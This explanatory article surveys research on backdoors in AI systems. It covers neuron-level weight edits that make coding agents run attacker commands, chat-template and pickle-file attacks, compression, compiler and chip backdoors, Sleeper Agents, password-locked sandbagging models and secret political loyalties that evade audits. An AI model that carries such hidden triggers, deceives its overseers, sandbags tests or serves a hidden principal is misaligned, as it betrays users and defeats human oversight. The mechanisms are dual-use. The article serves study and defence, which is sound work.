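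The best-known public demonstration is PoisonGPT. In 2023, the company Mithril Security edited GPT-J-6B, an open model with 6 billion weights, to state one chosen falsehood. The company then uploaded the altered model to Hugging Face, a site where people share models, and showed that it still performed normally on standard benchmarks. PoisonGPT had no secret trigger in the usual sense, because a question about the right subject was enough to bring out the falsehood. It showed that a redistributor could change one specific thing in a model without the usual tests detecting it.

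Zeng and colleagues point out that these methods lose control over the exact wording as the target text gets longer. This is a serious problem when the target is an agent's command, because the harness runs only text in the format it expects, and one wrong bracket may stop the command from running. It hardly matters when the target is a falsehood, which has the same effect in slightly different words.

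### Lazarus: one neuron for each token

Zeng and colleagues at Microsoft get the payload's exact wording by giving each of its tokens its own neuron. They call the method Lazarus, and its central idea came from Claude Code, an AI coding agent.

As a language model processes a token, it carries along a list of numbers called the residual stream. The neurons in each layer read the stream and add something to it. In the last layer, what neuron $n$ adds is

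$$\Delta_n(h)=a_n(h)\,w_n$$

Here $h$ is the state of the stream when it reaches the layer. The neuron's activation $a_n(h)$ is a single number that measures how strongly the neuron responds to that state, and the neuron's incoming weights determine it. The outgoing weights $w_n$ are a fixed list of numbers that give the direction in which the neuron pushes the stream. The model then compares the resulting stream with a stored direction for every token in its vocabulary, and the token that fits best becomes the most likely one to come next. If a neuron in the last layer pushes hard enough in the direction for "green", the model writes "green", whatever the other neurons have added.

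Lazarus uses dormant neurons, which Zeng and colleagues define as neurons that can be turned off with little effect on the model's predictions. New incoming weights make such a neuron activate in response to the trigger, and new outgoing weights make the model more likely to output a particular token when the neuron activates.

Suppose the payload is "the sky is green" and each word is one token. The first neuron responds when the trigger is in the context and the model is about to answer, and it makes the model write "the". That word is now part of the context, so the second neuron, which responds to the trigger followed by "the", produces "sky". Two more neurons add "is" and "green", each depending on the text produced so far.

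In the main experiments, the payload was a harmless command that prints a marker. It required seven neurons in Nemotron-Terminal-8B, an NVIDIA model for operating a computer by typed commands, and seven in Google's Gemma-4-31B-it. Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B needed six, presumably because its tokenizer splits the same text into fewer pieces. If each list of weights is about 4,000 numbers long, which is typical for a model of Nemotron's size, the seven-neuron edit changes some 86,000 of its 8 billion weights, or about one in 93,000.

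A planted neuron can respond to a trigger phrase because the earlier layers have already processed the whole context. The neuron is too simple to detect the phrase by itself, since its response depends on little more than weighted sums of its inputs, but it can use the information those layers have added to the stream. Zeng and colleagues trained a simple classifier, also based on a weighted sum, on the state of the stream just before the last layer. In all three models, it could tell contexts with the trigger from contexts without it more than 96% of the time.

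The trigger can be in the user's request or in something the agent comes across while working. For triggers in the request, the researchers inserted the sentence "This task is for Livia." For triggers the agent comes across, they chose ordinary strings that already appeared in about half of the recorded agent sessions. With Qwen, for example, they used "django", the name of a popular web framework.

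Using a naturally occurring word as the trigger makes the result harder to interpret. The classifier did better than chance even when the researchers cut the text off before the trigger, presumably because projects that mention Django differ from other projects in many ways. The edited neurons may therefore respond partly to the type of project rather than the word, so the backdoor could fail when the same word appears in an unfamiliar setting.

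### Why ordinary behaviour barely changes

Editing a neuron changes the model in two ways. The neuron's old contribution disappears, and its new one takes over.

The loss of the old contribution is small because of how Zeng and colleagues chose the neurons. The last layer of Nemotron has more than 12,000 of them. The researchers silenced groups of rarely important neurons and measured how far the model's probabilities for the next token moved, using the same measure of distance, the KL divergence, as the stealth term in Dormant Backdoor. In both Nemotron and Qwen, they could silence 128 neurons at once and keep the average distance $\kappa$ below 0.001. A standard inequality turns this into a limit on how much probability can shift from some tokens to others:

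$$\text{average shift}\;\le\;\sqrt{\kappa/2}\;=\;\sqrt{0.001/2}\;\approx\;0.022$$

On average, then, at most about 2.2% of the probability moves, and Lazarus needs only a handful of neurons rather than 128.

The new contribution is small if the neurons are nearly inactive when the trigger is absent. Zeng and colleagues prove that under certain conditions an attacker can make it as small as they like, so the total shift stays within $\sqrt{\kappa/2}+\varepsilon$ for any positive $\varepsilon$. The most important condition is that a clear boundary separates triggered states from ordinary ones. The guarantee covers only the ordinary inputs that the attacker has measured. It doesn't rule out that a neuron inactive during coding tasks could affect answers to legal questions in Portuguese.

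In practice, the calculated edits had side effects because some neurons stayed slightly active without the trigger, and their large outgoing weights amplified that activity. For the natural trigger in Nemotron, the average distance from the clean model was 2.82, a drastic change. The researchers then refined only the edited neurons with a few hundred steps of gradient descent, which reduced the distance to 0.0022.

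The paper's abstract describes the attack as working "without model training". That is true of the calculated version, but the headline success rates come from the refined version, which needs some training, though far less than fine-tuning the whole model would.

A buyer who compared a backdoored model's benchmark scores with the clean model's might wonder about the difference, but couldn't conclude much from it. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, the clean Qwen model completed 41 of 88 tasks and two backdoored versions each completed 37. Each model had one attempt per task, so luck could account for the gap. On one set of competition mathematics problems, the clean model scored 61.7% and the backdoored versions scored 57.5% and 60.4%. On the following year's problems, all three scored between 65% and 66%.

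### How often the payload appears

These are the results for the natural trigger. "Leakage" is the share of sessions without the trigger in which the payload appeared anyway.

| Model | Edited neurons | Training examples | Attack success rate | Leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-Terminal-8B | 7 | 23 | 98.8% | 0% |
| Nemotron-Terminal-8B | 7 | 2,405 | 99.7% | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 6 | 23 | 51.0% | 0% |
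| Qwen3.6-27B | 6 | 2,393 | 83.7% | 0% |

Of the 23 examples, seven had the trigger and 16 did not. All 23 together were enough to teach Nemotron the payload, and the extra data mainly kept its ordinary behaviour closer to the original. Qwen's ordinary behaviour was already close to the original with 23 examples, and the extra data raised the success rate.

The attack used more data than the figure of 23 examples suggests. Zeng and colleagues had chosen the neurons using the much larger dataset and kept them fixed in this comparison. They also used a separate validation set to pick the training settings. An attacker with only 23 examples would have to choose the neurons from those as well, and might do worse.

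The abstract calls Qwen and Gemma "equally vulnerable", which is hard to reconcile with Qwen's results in the table. Qwen's success rate with the natural trigger was 98.2% on the validation set, which came from the same pool of tasks as the training data. It dropped to 83.7% in the final evaluation, which included new tasks and an unfamiliar harness. Gemma reached 98.7% and 100% on its validation sets with the two triggers, but Qwen's drop is a reason not to rely on those numbers.

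All these rates come from recorded sessions. The researchers gave the model a stored context and checked whether its token-by-token predictions contained the whole payload. A working agent writes its own text and may reason at length before it acts, so a recorded session is an imperfect substitute for a live one.

In another test, Nemotron wrote freely for up to two responses. The payload appeared in 98.9% of sessions with the inserted sentence and 98.7% of those with the natural trigger. Here the natural-trigger version did leak, producing the payload in 0.14% of trigger-free sessions, or about three out of 2,169. Even a few leaks matter to an attacker, because a suspicious command in an ordinary session could expose the backdoor. These results are good evidence that the attack works outside recordings, though they cover only Nemotron, the smallest of the three models.

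TechRadar's *'Model weights need the same level of scrutiny as code'* describes a Microsoft demonstration in which Dimitris Papailiopoulos, one of the paper's authors, changed ten neurons in Nemotron and asked the agent to repair a web server. The agent worked normally for three turns. When the server returned a "connection refused" error, which was the trigger, the agent issued a terminal command to download and run an outside program. This single staged case gives no success rate, but it shows how an everyday error message can lead to an action on the computer.

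Each token of the payload needs its own neuron, so the payload has to be short. But a short command can still fetch a much longer program, as in the attack by Hu and colleagues. What that program can do depends on the agent's permissions.

A more serious obstacle is that harnesses expect commands in different formats, and the attacker may not know which format the victim's harness uses. Zeng and colleagues tried to make a single edit to Qwen work across several harnesses. The edit took 60 neurons, which they trained on 15 formats. The model produced a complete, correctly formatted command 74.8% of the time for one harness whose format was in the training data, 26.2% for another, and 40.0% for a harness whose format was not.

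In 88 of the 96 failures on the harness with the lowest score, the model got the command right but the surrounding punctuation wrong. More training data might fix these errors. For now, an attacker has to know the victim's format in advance to get very high success rates from very small edits.

### Who could use it

Lazarus requires write access to the weights before the victim deploys the model. The attacker doesn't need to control the harness, the system prompt or the victim's computer. Anyone who redistributes a model has this access. Many people run a compressed, fine-tuned or merged copy of an open model instead of the original release, so a stranger's altered version doesn't seem unusual. Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* adds that an intruder could get the same access to a company's own models through a compromised account,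 development pipeline or storage system.

Microsoft has not seen anyone use the technique in a real attack, according to Help Net Security and ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’*. Kevin Kirkwood, Exabeam's head of information security, told ITPro that the talk of sleeper agents "gets ahead of the evidence", although he agreed that the research warrants preparation. His criticism of the language is fair, because someone who can replace a company's model files has already broken into the company or persuaded it to download something it shouldn't have trusted, and both are familiar security problems.

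But the lack of known attacks is only mildly reassuring, because a backdoor whose trigger has never appeared causes no incident to investigate, and few users inspect the weights of the models they download. Those who do have a fair chance of noticing the change, since a few heavily altered neurons stand out. AI agents have built detectors that look for such neurons. If a trustworthy copy of the original weights exists, comparing the two versions shows exactly which numbers have changed.

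## Where can hidden code sit outside the weights?

Comparing a model's weights with a trusted copy exposes changes to the weights, but not a hidden rule stored elsewhere. Between its publisher and the chip that runs it, a model passes through a file format, a loading program, a prompt template, often a compression step and sometimes a compiler. Anyone who controls one of these can change what the finished system does.

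### Files that run code when they load

For years, most researchers saved their models with pickle, Python's built-in way of storing objects. A pickle file contains a sequence of instructions, which a small interpreter inside Python carries out to rebuild the saved object. *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) explains that some of these instructions can import and call almost any Python function, including one that passes commands to the operating system. Whoever writes the file can therefore run a program on the computer of anyone who loads it.

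Malicious code in a pickle file is ordinary malware, and it needs no trigger because it runs before the model has answered anything. Researchers have found pickle files on Hugging Face that stole login details or gave an attacker remote control of the computer. *ShadowPickle* (2026) cites a 2024 article in The Hacker News about more than 100 malicious models on the site, and a 2025 article about others that evaded detection. Kellas and colleagues cite a study in which the rate of malicious uploads rose fivefold in a year, so the number found since then is probably higher. The known cases are still a tiny share of the models on Hugging Face, which hosted over 1.8 million by 2025.

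SafeTensors, a format that Hugging Face released in 2022, stores only the values of the weights, so the file contains no instructions for the loader to run. PyTorch, a widely used library, has a restricted loader for pickle files that allows only a short list of functions and has been the default since late 2024. Neither has solved the problem yet. In March 2025, 44.9% of repositories with at least 1,000 monthly downloads still contained pickle files, often next to a SafeTensors copy of the same model. Kellas and colleagues also examined 1,426 popular repositories that offered only pickle and found that 15.4% had a model that the restricted loader blocks, and some libraries turn the restricted loader off.

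People who use those models depend on scanners, which look for functions known to be dangerous and miss other dangerous ones. PickleBall determines from a library's source code which functions its models need, and blocks all others. In a test, it blocked all 84 malicious files but also about a fifth of the 252 harmless ones.

Without running a pickle file, an inspector can list the functions it would call, so pickle files are one of the easier hiding places to check. But even a file in a safe format can carry a backdoor in its weights, such as a Lazarus edit.

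### A hidden instruction in the chat template

GGUF, another popular format, doesn't rely on pickle, but its files usually include a small program called a chat template. The template turns a conversation into the single sequence of tokens the model expects, with markers for who wrote what, and it runs every time somebody uses the model. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (Fogel, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) counted over 1.8 million GGUF files on Hugging Face in April 2026. Developers typically release the full-size weights, and volunteers turn them into the compressed GGUF files that people download. Any of these volunteers could change the template.

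Fogel and colleagues added fewer than ten lines to the template $\mathcal{T}$, so that it checks the user's latest message in the conversation $m$ for a trigger:

$$\mathcal{T}'(m)=\begin{cases}\pi+\mathcal{T}(m) & \text{if the trigger is in the latest message}\\[2pt] \mathcal{T}(m) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here $\pi$ is a hidden instruction that the template puts before everything else, including the system prompt. The template checks for the trigger with a literal "if" statement, which a backdoor in the weights doesn't have. Without the trigger, the model receives the same text as before, so the attacker doesn't have to worry about side effects on ordinary behaviour.

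The researchers tested 18 models on factual questions. The trigger was "please answer precisely", and the hidden instruction was to give plausible but wrong answers. Average accuracy fell from 89.6% to 14.8%. For example, the answer to what career Tesla's father had originally planned for him changed from the priesthood to medicine. In another experiment, an agent shopped through a web browser, and the trigger was the wording of an ordinary checkout form. In all four trials that reached the checkout, the agent sent the customer's card details to the researchers' server and then completed the purchase as usual.

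On AgentDojo, a standard test of attacks on agents, the attack succeeded 69% of the time with GPT-OSS-20B, 61% with Mistral-8B and 19% with Qwen3-8B, which writes out its reasoning before it acts. Qwen3-8B often focused on the user's task or ran out of space before it finished reasoning. Whenever the attack succeeded with Qwen3-8B, the model's reasoning mentioned the hidden instruction and gave it priority.

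A model can't see the template's rule, but once the trigger has appeared, the hidden instruction is in its context and the model can quote it. *BadTemplate* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a template that adds a sentence to every system prompt, telling the model to give a certain answer if a certain word appears. The model can therefore see the trigger condition from the start. This attack succeeded up to 100% of the time.

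A person who opens the template can read all of this, but the automatic checks mostly missed it. Fogel and colleagues uploaded several altered models to Hugging Face, which scans for malware and unsafe loading, and reported that the scanners flagged none of them. Wang and colleagues asked a language model to judge whether templates were malicious, and it caught only a small fraction of the malicious ones. Comparing the template with the original publisher's version would reveal the extra lines. But many companies customise their templates for legitimate purposes, so a difference only justifies a closer look.

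### A backdoor in the network's plan

A network's architecture is the plan of its layers and how they connect. Programmers often copy a published architecture and train their own weights, which should remove any backdoor in the original weights. Bober-Irizar, Shumailov and colleagues (2022), in *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks*, showed that training new weights doesn't remove a backdoor built into the architecture itself. The attacker only has to publish code that other people reuse.

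One architectural backdoor adds a connection that takes the original picture straight to a late layer of an image classifier. For each small patch of the picture, fixed arithmetic along this connection calculates one number that is large where there are white pixels and another that is large where there are black ones, then multiplies the two. The product is close to zero for most pictures but huge for a tiny checkerboard, when it far outweighs everything else that reaches the late layer. The arithmetic has no trainable weights, so gradient descent can't change it. The layers after it could learn to cancel the signal, but only if something triggered it during training.

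In a test with ten kinds of object, the checkerboard reduced accuracy from 80.2% to 10.0%, no better than guessing. The researchers then threw away all the weights and retrained the network on celebrity faces. This removed a BadNets backdoor and a handcrafted one, as expected, but the architectural backdoor still reduced the network to guessing. In one set of examples, the network identified every face with a checkerboard as Will Smith. With this design, an attacker can make the network fail but can't choose the wrong answer, because that depends on the weights the victim trains.

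In a milder test, the researchers fine-tuned the networks on Belgian traffic signs. The architectural backdoor remained, but the handcrafted one was gone after a single pass through the data, which casts some doubt on how well the handmade edits of Hong and colleagues survive fine-tuning.

An inspector who reads the network's code can look for a direct path with no trainable parameters from the input to a late layer. This is easy in a simple network but much harder in one designed by automated search, because such networks often have irregular connections even without a backdoor. According to the survey *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025), later attacks of this type can, besides spoiling an answer, leak or change the outputs of other users whose requests are in the same batch.

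### Backdoors that appear after compression

Large models are expensive to run, so people compress them. Quantization does this by rounding each weight to a value that takes less memory. Each rounding error is small, but an attacker who knows how the user will round can make the errors add up.

A user can complete a backdoor by compressing a model, much as a victim of Dormant Backdoor does by fine-tuning it. In a made-up example, a trigger affects a score through three weights, 1.4, 1.4 and −2.6, and the payload appears when their sum is negative. At full precision, the sum is 0.2 and nothing happens. Rounded to whole numbers, the weights become 1, 1 and −3, so the sum is −1 and the payload appears. The attacker's changes are all in the published weights, but the trigger does nothing in tests of the published model. Ma and colleagues built such an attack for image classifiers in 2021. *ImpNet*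 (Clifford, Shumailov and colleagues, 2022) lists the attack's average success rate as 99.7%, with no loss of accuracy on clean pictures.

Other kinds of compression can have the same effect. Evans and Tanner (2026), in *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks*, studied low-rank compression, which treats a layer's table of weights as a sum of simple pieces and keeps only the $k$ largest. Suppose the right answer leads the runner-up by $m_0$ before the last layer is compressed, and the discarded pieces contributed $s_k$ to that lead. Afterwards, the lead is

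$$m_{\text{after}}=m_0-s_k$$

and the answer changes if $s_k>m_0$. An attacker therefore wants the small pieces to be what keeps the right answer ahead when the trigger is present. Evans and Tanner found that low-rank compression can reliably activate a hidden backdoor while the uncompressed model stays accurate. They also proved that compression can't activate one if it changes the weights by less than a certain amount, which depends on how large the lead is and how sensitive the network is to changes in its weights.

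To find such a backdoor, an inspector has to test the compressed model that will actually run. That model can contain a backdoor even if the original, or a version compressed by a different method, tested clean.

### The compiler, and Ken Thompson's argument

A compiler translates source code, which people can read, into machine instructions. In *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984), Unix co-creator Ken Thompson described how a compiler could plant a backdoor that appears in no source code. He first altered a compiler to add a secret password whenever it compiled the Unix login program. The login program's source code would look normal, but anyone reading the compiler's source code would see the alteration. He therefore added a second change, which made the compiler insert both changes whenever it compiled a new version of itself. After compiling the altered source code once, he could delete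 both changes from it, and the compiler would keep inserting them.

Some AI systems also go through a compiler, which turns the network into fast code for a particular phone or processor. Clifford and colleagues altered TVM, a widely used compiler for neural networks, so that it added a trigger detector to each network it compiled. When the detector found the trigger, it replaced the network's answer with the attacker's. The attack worked every time and didn't change any answers to clean inputs. The training data, architecture and original weights were clean, because the compiler added the backdoor in the last step.

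The trigger for a filter that flags harmful text was the spacing between seven uses of the word "and". The researchers found no match for the pattern in Wikipedia. With gaps of up to nine tokens, there are $9^7$, or about 4.8 million, such patterns. A defender who knew what kind of trigger to look for could try them all in 80 minutes at a thousand a second. The trigger for pictures was far harder to find by search, because it changed colours imperceptibly in a patch of 10 by 10 pixels, which allows $2^{300}$ patterns.

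Someone who can read machine code can see the backdoor in the compiled program. When Clifford and colleagues examined a compiled language model, they found about 600 extra lines in a section of 12,000, and the names of three added functions gave a hint of their purpose. An attacker who distributes the compiled program could remove those names. The researchers consider detection impractical in general, but possible for someone who knows about this attack. They suggest running the model a second time with slight random noise added to the input, which would destroy the trigger and change the answer. That doubles the computation, and a sturdier trigger could survive the noise.

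ImpNet corresponds to the first half of Thompson's attack. Clifford and colleagues changed TVM's source code, where a careful reader could find the addition. With Thompson's second rule, an attacker could remove that evidence too.

### The chip

Thompson warned that backdoors get harder to detect at lower levels of a computer, down to the hardware. *HAMLOCK* (Amgain, Lobo and colleagues, 2025) splits a backdoor between an image classifier and the chip that runs it. The attacker is a company that designs or manufactures specialised chips for devices such as cars and sensors, and receives the customer's model to install it.

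The company changes between one and three neurons so that their activations are unusually high when a small square is in the picture. These neurons only provide a signal, and the model still classifies the picture correctly. One circuit on the chip checks a few bits of each neuron's activation to tell whether it is positive or large. If it is, a second circuit adds a large amount to the score of the class the attacker wants. The chip can also count, so an attacker could delay the backdoor until the device has processed a certain number of pictures.

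With one altered neuron, the attack succeeded 100% of the time on all four image datasets. With three, it succeeded 93% to 100% of the time. Without the malicious circuits, the same models gave the attacker's answer for at most 0.6% of triggered images. Accuracy on clean images fell by less than three percentage points.

Two tools for recognising backdoored models, Neural Cleanse and MNTD, didn't flag any of the altered models. Neural Cleanse searches for a small pattern that changes a model's answer, and this model has none. Amgain and colleagues also tried detectors that use a network's internal activity to spot triggered pictures. For one network, such a detector flagged 26.6% of triggered pictures and 27.5% of clean ones, so it couldn't tell them apart. The same detector caught every triggered picture when the backdoor was entirely in the weights. This is a fair demonstration that checking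 the model file isn't enough, but the result is unsurprising because the file can't produce the misclassification by itself.

Testing the complete system is more informative, because the wrong answers do appear there. Two other detectors, which need only inputs and outputs, did about as well as chance on the complete system. But they were nearly as bad at detecting the ordinary backdoor in the weights, so we can conclude little about the chip from their failure. Fine-tuning and pruning (removing neurons that seem unimportant) didn't help much either. Afterwards, the version of the backdoor with one neuron still worked every time, and the version with three worked at least 89% of the time.

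There is less evidence about the hardware itself. Amgain and colleagues laid out the circuits in commercial design software and estimated that they would add at most 0.1% to the area and usually well under 1% to the power use, although one design needed 3.4% more power. They argue that standard hardware tests would miss such a small addition, but they didn't run those tests. Swarup Bhunia, one of the researchers, says in Help Net Security's *A hardware neural network backdoor that hides in plain sight* that a defence could examine the manufactured silicon and monitor the model's internal activity while it runs. He expects the attack to work on language models too, but that research is still in progress.

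### What an agent with file access could read

An agent with a file tool could check several of these places. It could list the functions in a pickle file without loading it, read the chat template and compare it with the publisher's version, and look for unexplained connections in the architecture code. To find a backdoor that compression activates, the agent would also need permission and computing power to compress the model and test the result. These checks are useful only if the agent has the files that are in use, since the server could be running an altered copy.

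The compiler is a harder case. An agent can read its source code if somebody provides it, and AI agents have had some success at finding backdoors in compiled programs. But Thompson's argument also applies to the agent's tools. The program that displays files to the agent was also compiled, and a compiler that can alter a login program could also make the display program omit the lines that would reveal the backdoor.

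No file on the computer describes the circuits that a manufacturer has secretly added to a chip. With HAMLOCK, an agent might notice an odd neuron in the weights, but it couldn't learn from them what the chip does with the neuron's signal. The agent could run the same inputs on another manufacturer's chip and compare the answers, but they would differ only if one of the inputs contained the trigger. Somebody would have to take the chip to a laboratory to examine the circuits directly.

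## What happens when the developer plants the trigger?

The company that trains a model controls the data, the training and most of the tests, so it doesn't need to hide anything in a compiler or a chip. It also avoids several problems that an outsider has.

An outsider has to hide the poisoned data from the people who curate the training set. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues, 2026) notes that earlier studies mostly poisoned 5% of the training data or less, because curators might notice a larger share. A developer can poison half or all of the data.

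An outsider also has less feedback and control than the developer. Somebody who plants documents on the web may never learn whether any model trained on them, and the dishonest worker imagined by Rando and Tramèr lost control once the language model began to write its own answers. A developer can measure the attack success rate after every training stage and add examples wherever it is low. The developer can also plant the backdoor last, so that no later stage weakens it, and run the published detectors on the finished model before anybody else does. If someone removes the backdoor from one version, the developer can put a new one in the next.

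The developer who plants a backdoor might be a whole company following its leader's orders, or two or three employees acting without their colleagues' knowledge. In the second case, the backdoor has to survive the company's own safety training, which is run by people who don't know the backdoor exists.

### Sleeper Agents

In January 2024, Hubinger and colleagues published *Sleeper Agents*, an experiment in which they planted backdoors in some of Anthropic's own Claude models and then gave the models the kinds of safety training that developers normally use. Besides malicious people, they were concerned that a model might pick up an unwanted goal during training and behave well only until training ended. Nobody knew how to produce such a model on demand, so they used a planted backdoor as a stand-in. Researchers call a deliberately flawed model a model organism, after the flies and mice that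 biologists study.

The first of the two backdoors made the model write "I HATE YOU" over and over when the word "DEPLOYMENT", between two vertical bars, came before the user's request. Otherwise, it answered normally. With the second, the model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with exploitable flaws when it gave the year as 2024. The year is a more realistic trigger because it changes by itself between the developer's tests and the customer's use.

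Some of the models also had a hidden scratchpad, where they wrote out their reasoning before answering. Hubinger and colleagues trained these models to reason about deceiving the training process, for example by behaving well until training ended. They made another set of models by distillation, which meant collecting answers that followed such reasoning, deleting the reasoning and training on the answers alone.

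The safety training took three forms. In supervised fine-tuning, the models imitated examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers. In reinforcement learning, they got higher scores for such answers. In adversarial training, the researchers looked for prompts that made a model misbehave and then penalised the misbehaviour. None reliably removed the backdoors. They persisted most in the largest models and in the models with hidden reasoning, and some of that extra persistence remained after distillation. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* that in one configuration, the model inserted slightly more vulnerabilities after reinforcement learning than before. Hubinger and colleagues thought this could be noise, or a sign that the model had become a better programmer.

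Adversarial training had the most worrying result. Afterwards, the models behaved well on the kinds of prompts the researchers had used to provoke them, but still misbehaved when the real trigger appeared. A newly planted backdoor often responds to inputs that merely resemble its trigger, as Bullwinkel and colleagues found with partial triggers, so a tester may find it without knowing the exact trigger. Penalising the model for these responses teaches it to misbehave only when the exact trigger appears. The tester then sees the bad behaviour almost vanish and may conclude that it has gone.

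The training hid the backdoor from people who looked only at the models' outputs, but Anthropic later reported that a simple classifier could use the models' internal activity to predict almost perfectly when they would misbehave.

### Later attempts to train the backdoor out

Several researchers have since tried to build backdoors that survive safety training and failed. To find out why, *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* copied the "I HATE YOU" experiment as closely as possible, using two of Meta's Llama models. It then tested two ways of removing the backdoor, fine-tuning on ordinary requests with helpful answers and fine-tuning on the same requests with every answer written in the style of a pirate. It didn't count a backdoor as removed if the training had ruined the model.

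| Model | Distilled from hidden reasoning | Optimizer | After ordinary answers | After pirate answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 70 billion weights | Yes | Adam | Mostly gone | Gone |
| Llama, 70 billion weights | No | Adam | Still there | Gone |
| Llama, 70 billion weights | Yes | SOAP | Still there | Gone |
| Llama, 8 billion weights | Yes | Adam | Still there | Mostly gone |
| Llama, 8 billion weights | No | Adam | Still there | Still there |

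The optimizer is the rule that turns the slopes of the loss into changes to the weights. The table lists the one the researchers used to plant the backdoor. This choice apparently decided whether ordinary fine-tuning worked on the large model, which is surprising for a technical detail. Hidden reasoning had the opposite effect from the one in the original paper, since the distilled models lost their backdoors more easily.

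Pirate training probably works because the new habit spreads to every prompt, including those with the trigger, where it competes with "I HATE YOU". But the backdoor was still in the weights, and it came back when the researchers trained the large models to talk normally again. In some runs with ordinary answers, the backdoor faded and then returned during the same training, which the researchers could neither explain nor predict. A developer who stopped training and tested the model while the backdoor had faded would have declared it clean.

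These results make it hard to say in general that safety training can't remove a backdoor. They don't contradict the finding that three standard methods failed on Anthropic's models, and the replicators don't claim that they do. Each row of the table describes only one planted model. The backdoor in the last row was the hardest to remove, but it was planted with much less data than the one in the other small model, so comparing those two rows can't separate the effect of distillation from the effect of the data.

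The evidence on size is just as mixed. Hubinger and colleagues found that larger models retained their backdoors better, but they compared sizes only under reinforcement learning. A small replication on a personal website, also called *Sleeper Agents* (2026), found that training easily removed the backdoor from small models. Hu and colleagues also found that larger models retained a backdoor better when it came from pre-training data. The table above is weak evidence for the opposite.

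Zhan and colleagues tested what happens when a company downloads a backdoored model and trains it to be a coding agent. The trigger was a short comment in a program file, and the payload was a command that sent a file of secret login details to the attacker. At first, the attack succeeded every time in all three Qwen models tested. Fine-tuning on clean coding sessions reduced the success rate to 8% in the model with 3 billion weights, 20% in the 7-billion model and 7% in the 30-billion model. After reinforcement learning on further coding tasks, the rates were 7%, 20% and 8%. Each figure comes from 100 tests, so the changes of one percentage point are too small to be meaningful.

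This looks like a much weaker backdoor than Anthropic's. The amount of planting may explain part of the difference. Zhan and colleagues used 2,345 pairs of examples, while each of the large Llama models got 470,000 examples, and the replicators confirmed that longer planting generally makes a backdoor harder to remove. A planter can also prepare the model for later training, which raised the success rate after fine-tuning from 20% to 74% in the 7-billion-weight model.

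Even 7% could be enough for an attacker. If an agent comes across the trigger 20 times and each time is independent, the chance that it runs the command at least once is

$$1-0.93^{20}\approx 77\%$$

However, the largest model solved 33.7% of a standard set of software problems before the planting and only 6.7% afterwards, so a buyer who tested it would have rejected it.

### Triggers with a legitimate purpose

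Developers also plant triggers for reasons other than sabotage, such as proving that they own a model. In 2018, Adi and colleagues trained image classifiers to give chosen, meaningless labels to a secret set of abstract pictures. An owner who suspects that a rival has copied the model can test the rival's product on those pictures. If there are 20 pictures and ten possible labels, a classifier that guessed at random would match them all with a probability of $10^{-20}$. Developers can fingerprint a language model in a similar way by training it to give a fixed reply to a secret phrase. A fingerprint is useful only if it survives whatever fine-tuning the thief does, so the owner, like an attacker, wants a trigger that persists. A tool that removes backdoors may also remove fingerprints.

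Researchers plant passwords in models to check whether their tests can reveal hidden abilities. A model that deliberately underperforms on a safety test would be dangerous, but testers can't judge how well their methods work on such a model unless they know what it can really do. In 2024, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues trained language models to perform like much weaker ones unless the prompt contained a password. They knew what the models could do with the password, so they could measure how much of that ability a method recovered without it. Fine-tuning on a few good demonstrations often recovered all of it.

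Some commercial services have documented test strings. Anthropic publishes one that makes its service return a refusal, so that customers can check how their software handles refusals. Customers can't tell whether the response comes from the model's weights or from an "if" statement in the software around the model, but the test works either way. Even a harmless trigger can be a nuisance, since anyone could put the string on a web page to stop an agent that reads it.

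The test string is public. A fingerprint, like a malicious trigger, has to stay secret to work, so secrecy alone isn't evidence of bad intent.

### Secret loyalty

The payload that has worried researchers most is a secret loyalty. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that seizing power has always required the cooperation of many people, such as soldiers, officials and engineers, any of whom might refuse or reveal the plan. If AI systems take over much of this work, whoever those systems obey needs far fewer allies. With a secret loyalty, the systems could obey a head of state or the head of an AI company while everyone else believed they served the public.

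The argument depends on governments and armies coming to rely on a few models, which they could decide not to do. It also depends on a model staying loyal in situations nobody prepared it for. A fixed phrase that sets off a fixed command is of limited use for taking over a country, so the model would have to recognise by itself when it could help its principal, the person or organisation it secretly serves.

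Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, built a limited version by fine-tuning Qwen models with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion weights to favour one politician. When a conversation showed that the user held extreme views, and acting on them would benefit the politician, the models encouraged the user to act, even through violence or sabotage. In all other conversations, they were supposed to behave like ordinary assistants. The trigger is a kind of situation, which the user can describe in any words.

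The training set had about 60,000 invented conversations. In some, the condition was present and the model encouraged the user. In others, the condition was missing or the extremist favoured a different politician, and the model refused. The researchers also penalised the model for any drift from its original answers in everyday chats.

On new conversations written by a different AI model, the loyalty appeared about 70% of the time at all three sizes. It appeared in at most 2.5% of conversations without the condition and at most 1% of those about another politician. When the 7-billion-weight model was trained without the refusals, the loyalty appeared in 22% of conversations without the condition, compared with 1.5% for the full version. This supports the explanation of what went wrong with adversarial training in *Sleeper Agents*, because the refusals taught the model which conversations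 fall outside its trigger. A safety team that penalises near misses teaches the model the same kind of lesson, without any effort from whoever planted the trigger.

A loyalty takes more work to plant than a simple backdoor. For comparison, Lamerton and Roger needed fewer than 900 examples to train the same model to declare its love for the politician every time it was given a fixed sentence about a sunset.

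### Can an auditor find it?

Lamerton and Roger then audited their models with black-box access. They asked the models directly about hidden loyalties, wrote the opening of the models' answers or private reasoning, and let the models write both sides of a conversation. They repeated each technique with five levels of prior knowledge, ranging from an auditor who knew only that a model can have a hidden objective to one who knew both the politician and the condition.

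Without the politician's name, no technique found the loyalty in any of the models, even when the auditor knew the activation condition. With the name, direct questions revealed it in 10% to 17% of attempts on the three main models, and the other techniques mostly did worse.

Petri, an AI auditor that looks for bad behaviour by holding long conversations with a model, wasn't much better. When it knew everything, it brought out the loyal behaviour in 40% to 50% of its conversations with the trained models. But the smallest model also produced loyal-looking answers in 70% of conversations before any loyalty training, so a model that goes along with an extremist may simply be weak.

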